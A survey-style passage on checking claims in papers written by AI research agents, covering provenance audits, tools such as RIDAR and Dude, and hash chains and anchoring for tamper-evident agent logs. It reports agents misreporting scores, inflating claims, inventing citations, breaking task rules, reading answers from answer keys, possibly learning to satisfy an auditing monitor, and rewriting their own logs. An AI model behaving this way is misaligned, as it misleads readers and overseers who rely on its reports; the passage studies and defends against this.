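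5. The model turns the outline into a paper, one section at a time, and again names a source for each number and citation.
6. A final claim verifier compares the finished sentences with their sources, since errors can enter during step 5. The model then corrects or deletes the sentences that fail.

The final verifier compares numbers with the log and uses a language model to check whether a cited paper's abstract supports the claim. It checks descriptions of the method by looking for similar wording in the log. This is a fairly weak test, because a false description could pass if the log contained it too.

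The published accounts differ on what happens to claims that go beyond their evidence. According to Meng and colleagues, the system removes a claim if nothing supports it. *Science One Framework* (Meng and Pfister, 2026), a later description by Google, calls the system an experimental prototype and says it restates such claims more cautiously instead of removing them.

ScientistOne strips all evidence tags from the paper after the last check, so a reader who wants to know where a number such as 87.3 came from has no link to follow. Without the tagged draft and the log, the reader has to search the project's files or run the code again. If a co-author later changes 87.3 to 88.3, a program has no tag to check.

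Write-ups could keep this information, as data-to-paper does by including the links in the finished document. Solatorio (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, suggests putting the check in the software that displays the text. The software would mark a number as verified only after it passed a comparison with the data, and would treat every other number as unverified.

### An audit of 75 papers

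Meng and colleagues compared ScientistOne with four other research systems. Each wrote 15 papers, three on each of five computing problems, such as how to assign AI models to graphics processors. The audit consisted of four checks on each paper:

- Does the submitted code reproduce the reported score? They left out one problem, because its score depends on the speed of the computer.
- Does the code break the rules of the task, for example by using the official scoring program to tune its answer?
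- Do the cited papers exist?
- Does the method section describe what the code does?

| System | Scores reproduced | Papers that broke task rules | Nonexistent references | Methods matching the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist-v2 | 5 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
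| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |

The lowest rate of reproduced scores was 42% (5 of 12). Many of the failures involved scores from real runs reported in the wrong place. In one paper by AI Scientist-v2, the final solution scored 22.79, but the paper reported 25.39, which came from a side experiment that removed part of the method to test the effect. The model that wrote the paper had summaries of every experiment and used the wrong one. The same thing happened in three other papers. In one of them, the wrong score was worse than the right one, so the model was not always choosing the best score.

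An AutoResearchClaw paper reported a score of 1,538,006.69 on a scale from 0 to 1. The system had calculated this number, but it was an internal quantity with a different meaning. Other failures are weaker evidence of dishonesty. Five of the 15 AutoResearchClaw programs needed helper files that were missing when the auditors ran them, and some scores varied by 2 to 3% between runs because of uncontrolled random choices.

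DeepScientist shows why the audit needed more than one check. Nearly all its scores were reproducible, but a fifth of its references didn't exist and two thirds of its method sections didn't match the code.

ScientistOne clearly did best, but its developers also designed the audit and adapted the rival systems to the tasks. AI Scientist-v2 needed especially large changes. In all 15 of its runs, the adapted version submitted code other than the code the paper was about. Its poor result for method descriptions is therefore weak evidence about the original system. The mismatch may also have affected the score check, though Meng and colleagues consider that comparison valid.

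The audit can also miss problems. One ScientistOne solution inflated its score by rearranging columns of data. Only one of the five AI judges noticed, so the paper counted as clean. In the one ScientistOne paper that failed the method check, the text described a search guided by a language model, but the code never called one. The final claim verifier had missed this.

### Coverage and soundness

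Because ScientistOne records a source for each number as it writes, Meng and colleagues could also calculate a claim provenance rate:

claim provenance rate = numerical claims that match their cited log entry / all numerical claims

Across the 15 papers, 627 of 639 numerical claims (98.1%) matched. Most of the 12 failures were mistakes by the checking program, such as reading the 80 in "80GB GPU" as an experimental result. After inspecting all 12 by hand, Meng and colleagues estimated the true rate at about 99%.

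They don't describe a similar inspection of the 627 matches, and the rule for a match is loose. A number passes if it is within 5% of the logged value. If the log contains 87.3, anything from 83.0 to 91.6 passes, including the best seed's 88.4 reported as the mean or the baseline's 87.0 reported as the new method's result. The mistaken 84.8 in Nguyen and Bagci's example would also pass, because it is 3.7% above the true 81.8. The final verifier also accepts a match up to three lines away from the cited one, and those lines may well contain another seed's result. The separate check in step 2 protects the headline score better.

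Rasheed and colleagues define two broader measures, which apply to claims of any type:

provenance coverage = claims with a complete path to a source / all claims

provenance soundness = claim–source pairs in which the source supports the claim / all claim–source pairs

To decide whether a source supports a claim, a language model or another program gives the pair a score between 0 and 1, and the pair counts if it exceeds a chosen threshold. Coverage can be perfect while soundness is poor. Suppose the team's paper makes four claims, each with one link:

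| Claim | Linked source | Does it support the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| The new method averages 87.3% | Output of the averaging run | Yes |
| The baseline reaches 87.0% | The baseline's result file | Yes |
| The new method beats the baseline on every seed | Table of the five results | No, two of them are 86.1 and 86.9 |
| The improvement comes from the order of the training examples | Log of the third run | No, the log makes no such comparison |

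All four claims have a source, so coverage is 100%, but soundness is 50%. The claim provenance rate would be 100%, because both numbers match. Readers who see a link after every sentence could easily trust this paper more than it deserves.

The definition of soundness also has a weakness, because it judges each source separately. A claim that the new method beats the baseline by 0.3 points follows from their two results together, but neither result file supports it alone. Applied strictly, the formula would count two failures for this correct claim, unless the system first recorded the subtraction as a separate source.

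Kosmos, a research system from Edison Scientific, gives some idea of how large the gap between coverage and soundness can be. Every statement in its reports cites either code or a published paper, so coverage is complete by design. In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) had scientists check 102 statements from three reports, and 79.4% were accurate. The rate was 85.5% for statements about data analysis and 82.1% for those about the literature, but only 57.9% for those that combined or interpreted findings. The scientists did not see the cited code and papers, so these rates measure whether the statements were true, not whether their sources supported them.

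### The right value of the wrong variable

Inserting numbers from the result file instead of typing them reliably prevents some errors. Nobody can change 81.8 to 84.8 while revising a paragraph, and old values don't stay in the abstract after the table changes. Writers also can't invent a result while drafting the text, though someone could still put an invented value in the result file.

However, the software will insert whatever the placeholder refers to. Suppose the team's script has a macro called "mean accuracy" but mistakenly calculates the highest of the five results. Every build of the paper will then report that highest result, 88.4%, as the mean. This mistake may be harder to notice than a typing error, because the abstract, the table and the conclusion will all agree.

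In a sample checked by hand, Nguyen and Bagci's recalculation caught 14 of 16 wrong numbers. In the two it missed, the agent's code calculated something close to what the sentence described, such as a percentage of a slightly different total. Seeing the code can also mislead a checker. In an earlier audit, the auditor could read the agent's code and labelled 40 numbers as errors. A second audit, done without access to the code, gave a different result for 17 of them. In about ten of those cases, the first auditor had followed code for the wrong quantity.

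Each piece of code in Nguyen and Bagci's system has a one-line description of what it calculates, which a co-author can compare with the sentence in the write-up. This would probably catch many wrong variables, but they haven't tested it.

The words around a number can also become wrong. If a bug fix lowered all five results by half a point, the mean in the paper would change to 86.8% but would still be described as better than the baseline's 87.0%. *AI-Assisted Authoring for Transparent, Data-Driven Documents* (Piscitelli, De Rosa and colleagues, 2026) therefore computes phrases such as "better than" from the data too. In one example, "does not further improve" becomes "further improves" when the data change. Readers can point at a phrase to highlight the data behind it.

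A language model writes the code for each phrase, and the software checks that the code produces the author's exact words. Code that compares the wrong things can pass this check. Comparing the best seed's 88.4 with 87.0 gives "better than", and so does comparing the mean. After the bug fix, the mean would correctly give "worse than", but the best seed, now at 87.9, would still give "better than". For this reason, Piscitelli and colleagues tested the generated code on altered data. An author could test any inserted number the same way, by changing an input that should affect it and checking whether the number changes as expected.

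## Checking sentences against the numbers

A sentence can overstate a result even if every number in it is correct and traceable. Suppose the team in the classifier example writes that the new method "clearly outperforms" the baseline, with 87.3% against 87.0%. Both numbers match the record, but the record doesn't justify the word "clearly".

Evidence supports a claim if it establishes the claim as strongly and as broadly as the text states it. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026) uses nearly the same definition in its instructions to an AI judge, and adds that repeating an opinion elsewhere in the paper is not evidence for it.

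### Does 87.3 clearly beat 87.0?

Suppose the baseline's 87.0 is also the mean of five seeds. The standard error of the difference between the two means, a measure of its uncertainty, is

SE = √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

where s is the standard deviation and n the number of seeds for each method. The new method's standard deviation is 0.89 points. The team didn't report the baseline's, so assume it is the same. The standard error is then √(0.89²/5 + 0.89²/5), or about 0.56 points.

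The lead of 0.3 points is about half a standard error. If the two methods were equally accurate, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 61% of the time. The 95% confidence interval, a range of plausible values for the true difference, runs from about −1.0 to 1.6 points, so the new method could easily be worse.

The assumption about the baseline matters little. Even if the baseline scored exactly 87.0 on every seed, the standard error would be 0.40, still larger than the lead. If its results vary as assumed, the team would need about 70 seeds per method before a lead of 0.3 equaled two standard errors.

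The calculation also treats the two sets of runs as independent. If each seed gave both methods the same order of training examples, their results might rise and fall together, and a seed-by-seed comparison could reveal a small but consistent lead.

The team could fairly write that the new method averaged 0.3 points higher over five seeds, a small difference compared with the scatter between runs. Calling the methods equally accurate would be unjustified, because the data are also compatible with a true lead of 1.6 points.

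### Seven kinds of claim

Different claims need different evidence, so it helps to sort them by what would check them:

| Kind of claim | Example | What would check it | Program or judgement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction and size | Accuracy rose by 0.3 points | Subtracting the recorded means | Program |
| Comparison | The new method clearly outperforms the baseline | The difference, its standard error, and whether both methods had the same data and tuning | Program for the arithmetic, judgement for fairness |
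| Scope | It wins on every seed, or is the first of its kind | A count of cases, a list of what the team tested, or a literature search | Program for counts, judgement for the rest |
| Statistical significance | The gain is significant | Recalculating the test | Program, once someone has chosen a suitable test |
| Cause | The order of the examples produced the gain | A run that changes only the order | Judgement |
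| Method description | The team trained for 400 epochs | The code, settings and log | Program for single settings, judgement for the logic |
| Omitted caveat | The paper leaves out that two runs crashed | Comparing everything in the record with the text | Mostly judgement |

One sentence often contains several of these claims. "Our training order significantly improves accuracy on all datasets" combines claims about direction, significance, scope and cause, and a checker has to check each one separately. Omitted caveats are especially hard to check because they don't appear in any sentence, so the checker has to start from the record and look for what the paper left out.

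### Rules for "significant", "every" and "linear classifiers"

In *ScientistCrew*, Nguyen and Bagci (2026) build on their earlier number checker and describe a team of AI agents that writes papers. Before the writing starts, one agent lists every claim the paper may make, with its evidence, strength and scope. Code then checks the list against fixed rules, and rejects a comparison labelled "strong" unless a statistical test gives a p-value below 0.05. A claim with the word "every" or "all" needs two counts, the number of cases where it holds and the number it covers. The claim that the new method beats 87.0 on every seed would fail, because it holds for only three of the five seeds.

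Even simple rules can misread language. One check classified a sentence saying that a result was not significant as a claim of significance, and Nguyen and Bagci had to correct the error.

Two people then audited five finished papers, two from ScientistCrew and three from a single agent. They found one wrong number among 618, but five sentences that claimed too much. One ScientistCrew abstract began "Label noise lowers the accuracy of linear classifiers", although the study had tested only one kind of linear classifier, logistic regression. The system's AI auditor had approved similar wording in the draft because it was linked to a listed claim about logistic regression, and that claim was true.

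Nguyen and Bagci responded by making the system also list what the study did not test. Nguyen and Bagci ran three versions of the check on the same papers:

| Check | Overreaching sentences caught (of 5) | Acceptable sentences flagged (of 173) |
|---|---|---|
| Original AI auditor | 3 | 24 |
| AI auditor with the list of limits | 4 | 21 |
| Code alone, using the same list | 2 | 12 |

The improvement is only one sentence, and the researchers wrote the new rules after reading the errors, so this is weak evidence that the list helps. The comparison with planted errors may be more informative. When the researchers exaggerated six claims in a finished paper, the original auditor caught all six in each of three trials. Exaggerations that an agent writes itself may well be harder to notice than planted ones.

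Claims to be "first" need evidence from outside the project. A literature search can refute such a claim but can't fully prove it, and an AI model can also refute it wrongly. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) found that models often call a published paper a near match for a research question even when the two differ in several core ways. When the models checked each paper separately, they rejected 120 of 138 wrong matches and kept 230 of 245 correct ones, so a second check is worthwhile.

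### How RIDAR audits an agent's work

Causes and omitted caveats require a look at the whole project. Siow, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *RIDAR*, built a system that reads an agent's trajectory, the full record of its reasoning, commands and outputs. It looks for 14 types of research integrity violation, from invented citations to tuning on test data. It asks 22 questions in all, and eight of them concern claims:

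1. Do the numbers, comparisons and procedures match the records, and is each number the quantity that its label describes?
2. Do words such as "all", "verified" and "significant" cover only what the records show?
3. Does each causal explanation rest on an experiment that isolates the cause?
4. Does the credit for the main result go to its real source, such as a solution the agent downloaded?
5. Do the doubts and problems that the agent admitted while working appear in the report?
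6. Do unfavourable results, including unfinished runs, appear in the report and its conclusions?
7. Did the agent do a targeted search before claiming to be first or novel?
8. Does earlier work already contain the method or conclusion that the agent presents as its own?

In RIDAR, an AI model called the Analyzer reads the trajectory one segment at a time. It notes the goals, constraints and results, and compares each claim with the lines that should support it. A second model, the Verifier, checks every suspected violation and then reads the whole trajectory for anything the Analyzer missed. The two models come from different companies, which makes them less likely to overlook the same things. Ordinary code makes sure the Analyzer has read every segment and answered every question. RIDAR reports a violation only if both models agree, and gives the exact lines of evidence.

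In one trajectory, an agent built an image classifier by combining several models. To test whether its choice of models was stable, it repeated the selection on 40 random resamples of the data. It reported that the chosen core appeared in more than 90% of them. One model appeared in 38 of the 40, but two others appeared in only 25 and 22. The agent also later added a fourth model without repeating the test. RIDAR classes this as misreporting because the records contradict the text.

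Another agent had developed a faster way to generate text and called it "the most cache-efficient among parallel decoders". The agent had measured an advantage over one rival but had no comparable figure for another. The claim counts as inflated because the records neither support nor contradict it.

### How reliable are RIDAR's findings?

Seventeen AI researchers marked the violations in 60 trajectories by hand. RIDAR found 83.3% of them (its recall), and 87.1% of the violations it reported matched one the researchers had marked (its precision). Another language model decided which reported violations matched, so both figures depend partly on that model's judgement.

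Siow and colleagues then ran RIDAR on 300 other trajectories, from six combinations of model and agent software. It reported 3,964 violations and found at least one in 299 trajectories. Misreporting and inflated claims made up 57.6% of the total. RIDAR's instructions forbid it to dismiss a problem for being minor, so these figures don't mean that nearly every project was badly flawed. At the precision measured earlier, several hundred of the findings would be false alarms.

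RIDAR can also intervene while an agent is still working. In this mode, a single Analyzer follows the trajectory as it grows, and a supervisor program passes any violation to the agent at the next opportunity. Many violations appear only in the final report, so when the agent tries to finish, the supervisor keeps the session open until the Analyzer has compared the report with the whole record. The agent then gets a limited number of chances to correct the report.

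Siow and colleagues repeated 60 of the projects with this supervision. The average number of violations at the end fell from 14.9 to 9.4, or 36.8%. However, the full version of RIDAR counted the violations using the same questions as the supervising Analyzer. Some of the improvement could therefore come from agents learning to satisfy RIDAR, and a count by people would be better evidence. In 8 of the 60 projects, the supervised agent ended with more violations than before. The supervising Analyzer had missed most of the violations that remained in those eight.

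### YouRA and the flags that people confirmed

*YouRA* (Woo, Lee and Huang, 2026) describes a research system that tries to prevent unsupported statements by giving its writing agent a better record. The system keeps a file of its hypotheses, their test results and links to the evidence. Before it drafts a paper, it labels each prediction as supported, partially supported, refuted or inconclusive. AI reviewers later compare the draft with this record.

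Woo and colleagues compared YouRA with AI Scientist-v2 and with MLR-Agent, a simpler system. Each system wrote 30 papers. Four language models searched these papers for invented methods, faked results, mathematical errors and false citations, and people then checked 270 of the flags. They confirmed 203, or 75.2%, but the rate depended heavily on the type of error:

| Type of flag | Confirmed by people |
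|---|---|
| Invented method | 92 of 102 (90.2%) |
| Faked result | 64 of 85 (75.3%) |
| Mathematical error | 15 of 21 (71.4%) |
| Nonexistent or incorrect citation | 32 of 62 (51.6%) |

People also disagreed with each other. An additional evaluator rechecked 90 flags and agreed with the original decision on 69. In 18 of the 21 disagreements, the additional evaluator was stricter.

Woo and colleagues used these rates to correct the automatic counts. For YouRA, 75.6% of the checked flags were real, so they estimated that its 420 flags included 317 unsupported statements. The corrected counts were 298 for AI Scientist-v2 and 429 for MLR-Agent. The correction accounts for false alarms but not for errors that all four models missed, so the true numbers may be higher.

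YouRA therefore did clearly better than MLR-Agent, but not measurably better than AI Scientist-v2. YouRA and AI Scientist-v2 differed by 19 statements, with a 95% confidence interval from −45 to 86. Woo and colleagues rightly interpret this as a lack of evidence for a difference, not as evidence that the systems are equal. AI judges still gave YouRA's papers higher overall scores than AI Scientist-v2's, so a higher score did not mean measurably fewer unsupported statements.

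### Comparing the method section with the code

Human-written papers also describe methods that differ from their code. *SciCoQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) collects 92 real examples from complaints on GitHub and attempts to reproduce papers. It sorts them into three types: the code does something different from the paper, lacks a step the paper describes, or includes an important step the paper leaves out. A default setting that differs from the paper doesn't count if users can change it to the value in the paper. The best of 22 language models found only 46.7% of the 92 examples.

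Steps missing from the paper were especially hard to find. Suppose the team's code removes blurred pictures before training, but the paper doesn't mention it. A checker that starts with the paper and looks up each statement in the code may never notice the extra step.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Dude*, deal with this by searching in both directions:

- One AI agent lists the checkable statements in the paper, and another looks for the code that carries them out. If a reported mismatch depends on a detail that the paper never gave, the agents go back to the paper for a more exact description and compare again.
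- Another agent starts with the code and lists its important steps. The system filters out trivial ones, and a further agent looks for the rest in the paper.

With GPT-5.4, Dude found 74 of the 92 real mismatches, compared with 54 for GPT-5.4 alone. Its precision was 93.7% with the filter and 74.3% without it. On 20 recent conference papers, Dude reported 45 real mismatches and 3 false ones, but nobody knows how many it missed. Its recall on the 92 examples may overstate how well it finds mismatches in general, since somebody had already noticed all of these.

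Reading the code can reveal errors that running it would miss. *Beyond the Text* (2026) describes a project that claimed to reduce an error measure from 0.1829 to 0.1539 with a particular technique. The program ran, but it used a different one.

### A society of 936 AI scientists

*A Society of AI Scientists*, a November 2026 preprint led by Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall of the company alphaXiv, is the largest test of how well agents check each other's claims. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) reports that 936 agents from 35 laboratories wrote 936 studies over twelve weeks. People chose the topics and set the budgets but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. The agents kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers to the output files they came from.

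Agents also audited the headline findings by recalculating them from the saved output, and every claim they tested matched. This is good evidence that the agents copied and calculated their headline numbers correctly. The audits started from existing output, so they provide little evidence about whether the experiments were sound.

The agents were much worse at interpreting their results. Of 552 abstracts that reported a null result (no significant effect), 68% treated it as proof that there was no effect. The classifier team would make the same mistake if it concluded from its difference of 0.3 points that the two methods are equally accurate. Agents also mistook technical faults for discoveries. One group plotted thousands of errors from an overloaded service as a "collapse" of self-improvement.

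In the last week, one laboratory founded the *Journal of Agent Research*, whose editor and referees were also agents. The referees saw only the text of each paper. They found the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, because those versions disclosed the limitation. The agent editor concluded that such referees "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one".

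When the referees ran out of credit, the editor read the code of three waiting papers instead and found a serious mismatch in each within 15 minutes. One program that was supposed to verify answers looked them up in the answer key, and another replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. After the editor's warning, a different agent checked its own paper, found leaked answers and withdrew it. Without the leak, the paper's accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

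A guest editor then turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the saved data. Of the 156 criticisms that referees had called major, 77 overturned the paper's main conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 minor ones. Referees who read only the text were therefore useful for suggesting what to test, but their severity ratings did not reliably predict which criticisms would overturn the conclusion.

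This also makes one of the preprint's more favorable results hard to interpret. Two AI judges compared 202 of the agents' studies with similar papers by people, and scored the agents' studies 2.08 points higher out of 10 on how well the claims matched the evidence. Maier notes that the judges read only the text, and that the agents' overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory.

A good record makes claims easier for an AI auditor to check. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) took 50 claims from each of three research systems and exaggerated 25 of them. An AI auditor identified the false claims with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.965 out of 1 for the system that recorded checkpoints and provenance, and did less well on the other two. Such an auditor relies on the record, so it might miss a false claim if an agent could rewrite its own logs.

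## Hash chains, signatures and timestamps

It is hard to stop an agent from rewriting its log on a computer that the agent or its owner controls, but software can make such edits detectable. A single hash of the whole log file isn't enough to check that existing entries are unchanged. The hash changes every time a run adds to the log, and nobody can tell from the new hash alone whether the program added a line at the end or somebody altered an old one.

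### A chain of three entries

In a hash chain, the program combines each new entry with the previous hash:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ)

H is the hash function, and h₀ is an agreed starting value such as zero. Each hash therefore depends on every entry up to that point.

Suppose the classifier team's log contains the test accuracies for the first three seeds, 86.1, 86.9 and 87.2%. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces 64-character hashes, so this example uses a toy function. It drops the decimal point, adds the previous hash, multiplies by 37 and keeps the last three digits. For the first entry, which has no previous hash, 861 × 37 is 31,857, so the hash is 857. Someone then changes the second accuracy to 88.9%, which would raise the mean of the five seeds from 87.3 to 87.7%.

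| Seed | Original accuracy | Hash in the log | Accuracy after the edit | Recalculated hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.1% | 857 | 86.1% | 857 |
| 2 | 86.9% | 862 | 88.9% | 602 |
| 3 | 87.2% | 158 | 87.2% | 538 |

Anyone who recalculates the second hash gets 602, but the log contains 862. If the forger replaces 862 with 602, the mismatch moves to the third entry, because hashing 602 with 87.2 doesn't give 158. Removing the second entry or swapping it with the third would also break the chain. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a system that decides which tools an AI agent may use, includes a program that recalculates the chain from the beginning and reports the first break.

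The toy function has only 1,000 possible hashes, so a forger could easily find a different entry with the same hash. With a secure hash function, that would take an impractical amount of computing.

### Rewriting the whole chain

The forger can also replace 158 with 538. All three hashes then match, and nothing in the log shows that the second accuracy was ever 86.9%. A computer can recalculate thousands of hashes almost instantly, so a chain alone gives little protection against its owner or an agent that can run code and write to the log.

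The team could add a digital signature, a code calculated from the data and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check it. If the team signs 158, an intruder without the secret key can't produce a valid signature for 538. But the team can still sign 538, and so can an agent with access to the key.

Somebody else needs a copy of an earlier hash to detect a rewrite by the owner. Suppose the team emails the third hash, 158, to a journal on Friday, and someone rewrites the log on Monday. The third hash is now 538, so the journal can tell that this isn't the log the team had on Friday. If the team had only added entries, bringing the log to five, the third hash would still be 158. The journal doesn't need to see the log before publication, so the team can keep its results private until then.

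Sending a hash to an outside party in this way is called anchoring. An anchor protects only the entries that exist when it is made. If somebody changed 86.9 on Thursday, the team would send 538 on Friday and the journal would have nothing to compare it with. Somebody could also rewrite the fourth and fifth entries until the team sends another hash.

### Timestamps that the timekeeper can't fake

Chaining hashes to date documents predates AI agents and blockchains. Haber and Stornetta (1991), in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, wanted to give digital files the protection that numbered pages and a witness give a laboratory notebook.

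The simplest solution is a service that keeps a dated copy of each document, but it would need a lot of storage and could read everyone's documents. Haber and Stornetta therefore had clients send only a hash. The service would add the time, sign both and return them as a certificate, so it wouldn't need an archive. It could still help a dishonest client by signing a false date.

Their solution was to link the certificates of different clients. Each certificate contains data from the previous one, and each client learns who made the next request. To backdate a document, the service would have to insert it before certificates that other clients already hold. A sceptic can ask the next client for their certificate, then the client after that. The remaining way to cheat is to invent a chain of certificates "long enough to exhaust the most suspicious challenger".

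Haber and Stornetta also proposed a method that needs no central service. The document's hash determines, as if by lottery, which k clients must sign and date it. If a fraction ε of all clients would lie, a forger would need to try about

(1/ε)ᵏ

different hashes before the lottery selected only liars. With one liar in ten and 20 witnesses, that is 10²⁰ attempts.

Many current systems use trusted timestamping, a simpler arrangement in which an authority signs the hash and the time. This is convenient, but users have to trust the authority's clock and honesty.

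A timestamp shows that a document existed by a certain date, but not how long before then it was written. On Friday, the team could timestamp a two-year-old log or one that somebody made up that morning. *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* (Bayer, Haber and Stornetta, 1992) explains that to prove it is no older than a certain date, a record has to include something that nobody could have predicted before then. When the team starts the log, it could copy that morning's share prices into the first entry. Together with a timestamp on Friday, this would limit when anyone could have written the log.

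A timestamp can also stay valid after its hash function becomes insecure, if someone renews it with a better function beforehand. Haber and Stornetta's first paper suggested timestamping only the old certificate again. Bayer and colleagues corrected this to timestamping the document and the certificate together, because otherwise someone who later found two documents with the same old hash could swap them.

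### Merkle trees

Following a chain from one entry to a trusted hash can take as many steps as there are entries between them. Bayer and colleagues shortened the process with a hash tree, now usually called a Merkle tree after Ralph Merkle, who had used one for a directory of encryption keys. The program hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until a single hash, the root, remains. If a, b, c and d are the hashes of four log entries, then

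P = H(a, b), Q = H(c, d), root = H(P, Q)

Suppose the journal has the root and wants to check the third entry. The team sends that entry with d and P. The journal calculates c from the entry, then Q from c and d, then the root from P and Q. If the result matches its copy, the entry was in the tree. The journal does not need to see the other three entries.

Such proofs stay short because doubling the number of log entries adds only one hash to the proof. A proof needs about 10 hashes for 1,000 entries and 20 for a million.

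A similar proof shows that a log has only grown. When the log reaches eight entries, the first four form the left half of a larger tree:

new root = H(old root, N)

where N is the combined hash of the four new entries. A journal that kept the old root needs only N to check that the first four entries are still there, unchanged and in the same order. Logs of other lengths need a few more hashes, but these proofs stay short too.

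One root can represent many people's documents, so publishing it widely costs little per document. Bayer and colleagues suggested a daily newspaper advertisement, because libraries in many places keep old newspapers and a forger would have to alter every copy. According to Decentralized Thoughts' *The first blockchain or how to time-stamp a digital document* (2020), the company Surety has used these ideas since 1995 and prints its current hash in The New York Times.

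### From secure logs to public ones

An intruder who takes over a computer will often try to erase the evidence from its log. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a sealing system for agent records, credits the security researchers Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey with a method that protects entries made before the break-in. The computer replaces its secret key as it writes and deletes the old one, so the intruder finds only the current key and can't forge earlier entries, though entries written after the break-in are unprotected.

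In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach assumed that the log's keeper might be dishonest, so the keeper has to prove to auditors that specific entries are still present and that the log is consistent with what they saw before. Their tree-based log could record more than 1,750 events per second and answer more than 8,000 audits per second, which makes frequent checks practical.

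Certificate Transparency applied this approach to the web's digital certificates, which browsers use to tell whether a site is genuine. Its public logs let a site's owner notice a false certificate. A dishonest log operator could try to show the false certificate to browsers but hide it from the owner. In a draft of the specification, Laurie notes that people can detect this by comparing the roots they received. Someone also has to keep the old roots, because without them, according to transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures*, the operator could recalculate the whole tree around an altered record, as the forger did with the three-entry chain.

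The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, now has a more general version. In *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues (2026) describe public logs of signed statements about software, such as a list of a program's components. Whoever registers a statement gets a signed receipt that others can check offline. Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge that transparency "does not prevent dishonest or compromised Issuers", though it makes it harder for issuers to deny or hide their statements.

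### Agent Flight Recorder

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, combined a chain, a tree and an outside anchor in a log for AI agents. For each action, the recorder stores:

- the action that the agent proposed, the rules that software checked it against, and any human approval
- the command that ran and what it changed
- the sources the agent had read, with their hashes
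- the versions of the agent and its tools
- any other agent that had delegated the task

The log leaves out the model's reasoning, partly because its format varies between models and some providers may forbid customers to record it. The recorder can encrypt the contents of each action and store them separately, so an auditor can, for example, get the key to three actions without access to the rest.

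Each entry contains the hash of the one before. After every 100 entries, the recorder builds a Merkle tree and combines its root with the previous batch's result:

Rₜ = H(Mₜ, Rₜ₋₁)

where Mₜ is the root of batch t. It then publishes Rₜ on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain. Anyone can compare the log with the published value, and a missing batch leaves a gap.

Recording an event took about 48 microseconds at the median and used 512 bytes, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for a plain log. About one event in 100 took around 30 milliseconds, because the recorder had to prepare a blockchain transaction. This overhead is negligible for an agent that trains models for hours. The main measurements used simulated workloads, but 38 events from real coding agents showed a similar pattern. Anchoring 100,000 events would cost an estimated $2.30 on a cheap secondary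 network, or $6,885 on the main Ethereum blockchain.

Bindschaedler and colleagues then tampered with a log of 10,000 events at ten different places:

| Tampering | Detected with the chain | With the tree added | With the anchor added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reordering entries | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Writing a second version of the log | 0% | 0% | 100% |

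The chain missed changes to the last entry because no later entry contained its hash. The last row matters most when an owner rewrites a log. The second version was consistent throughout, like the chain that ends in 538, and only the anchor exposed it. The perfect scores are less impressive than they look because the mathematics guarantees them if the program has no bugs and the anchor is safe.

Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend a blockchain for disputes between organisations that haven't agreed on a neutral party. For those that have, they say a timestamp authority or public log may be cheaper and simpler. Authors and a journal could easily agree on such a service in advance. Whichever anchor is used, the research team has to keep the full log, because nobody can recover lost entries from a hash.

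Completeness is "an explicit non-goal" of the recorder. If an agent trains a sixth seed without using the recorder, the log will have no entry for that run and every check will still pass.

### Draft standards for agent logs

Standards for agent logs were still mostly drafts in late 2026. One such draft, *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), proposes a common format in which each record contains the SHA-256 hash of the previous one. Signatures and outside timestamps are optional. When a session ends, the software calculates a hash for the whole session, which the draft recommends storing in a separate append-only system. The current version dates from August and expires in February 2027 unless Sharif renews it.

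For privacy, the format forbids storing raw inputs and outputs, so a record would contain the hash of a result file but not the 86.9% inside it. A research team would also have to keep the file. Privacy law can require someone to delete a record, which would normally break the chain. Sharif's draft replaces the deleted record with a marker that keeps the original hash. *aiAuthZ* chains hashes of the contents, so an operator can erase the contents without breaking the chain.

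Other proposals build on the IETF's public-log standard. *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) would have an independent custodian keep the log of an agent's actions. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) would link records from users, agents and outside services. The IETF hasn't adopted any of these individual proposals, and in July it declined a request for a meeting to set up a working group on agent auditing.

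Two formal standards on AI logging are further along. The international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft by June, according to *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026). Its European counterpart, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1*, went out for comment in May, with publication planned for May 2027.

### What a valid chain proves

Without an anchor, a valid chain shows only that the entries and hashes in the log agree with each other. Suppose instead that the journal received 158 on Friday and the log still matches it:

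| Statement | Does the anchored chain prove it? |
|---|---|
| By Friday, the log contained 86.9% for the second seed | Yes |
| Nobody has changed that entry since | Yes |
| The second entry came before the third in Friday's log | Yes |
| The second run took place before the third | No, only the order of the entries is fixed |
| The second run took place at the time in its entry | No, the clock or the entry may be wrong |
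| The second seed really reached 86.9% | No |
| The log includes every run | No |

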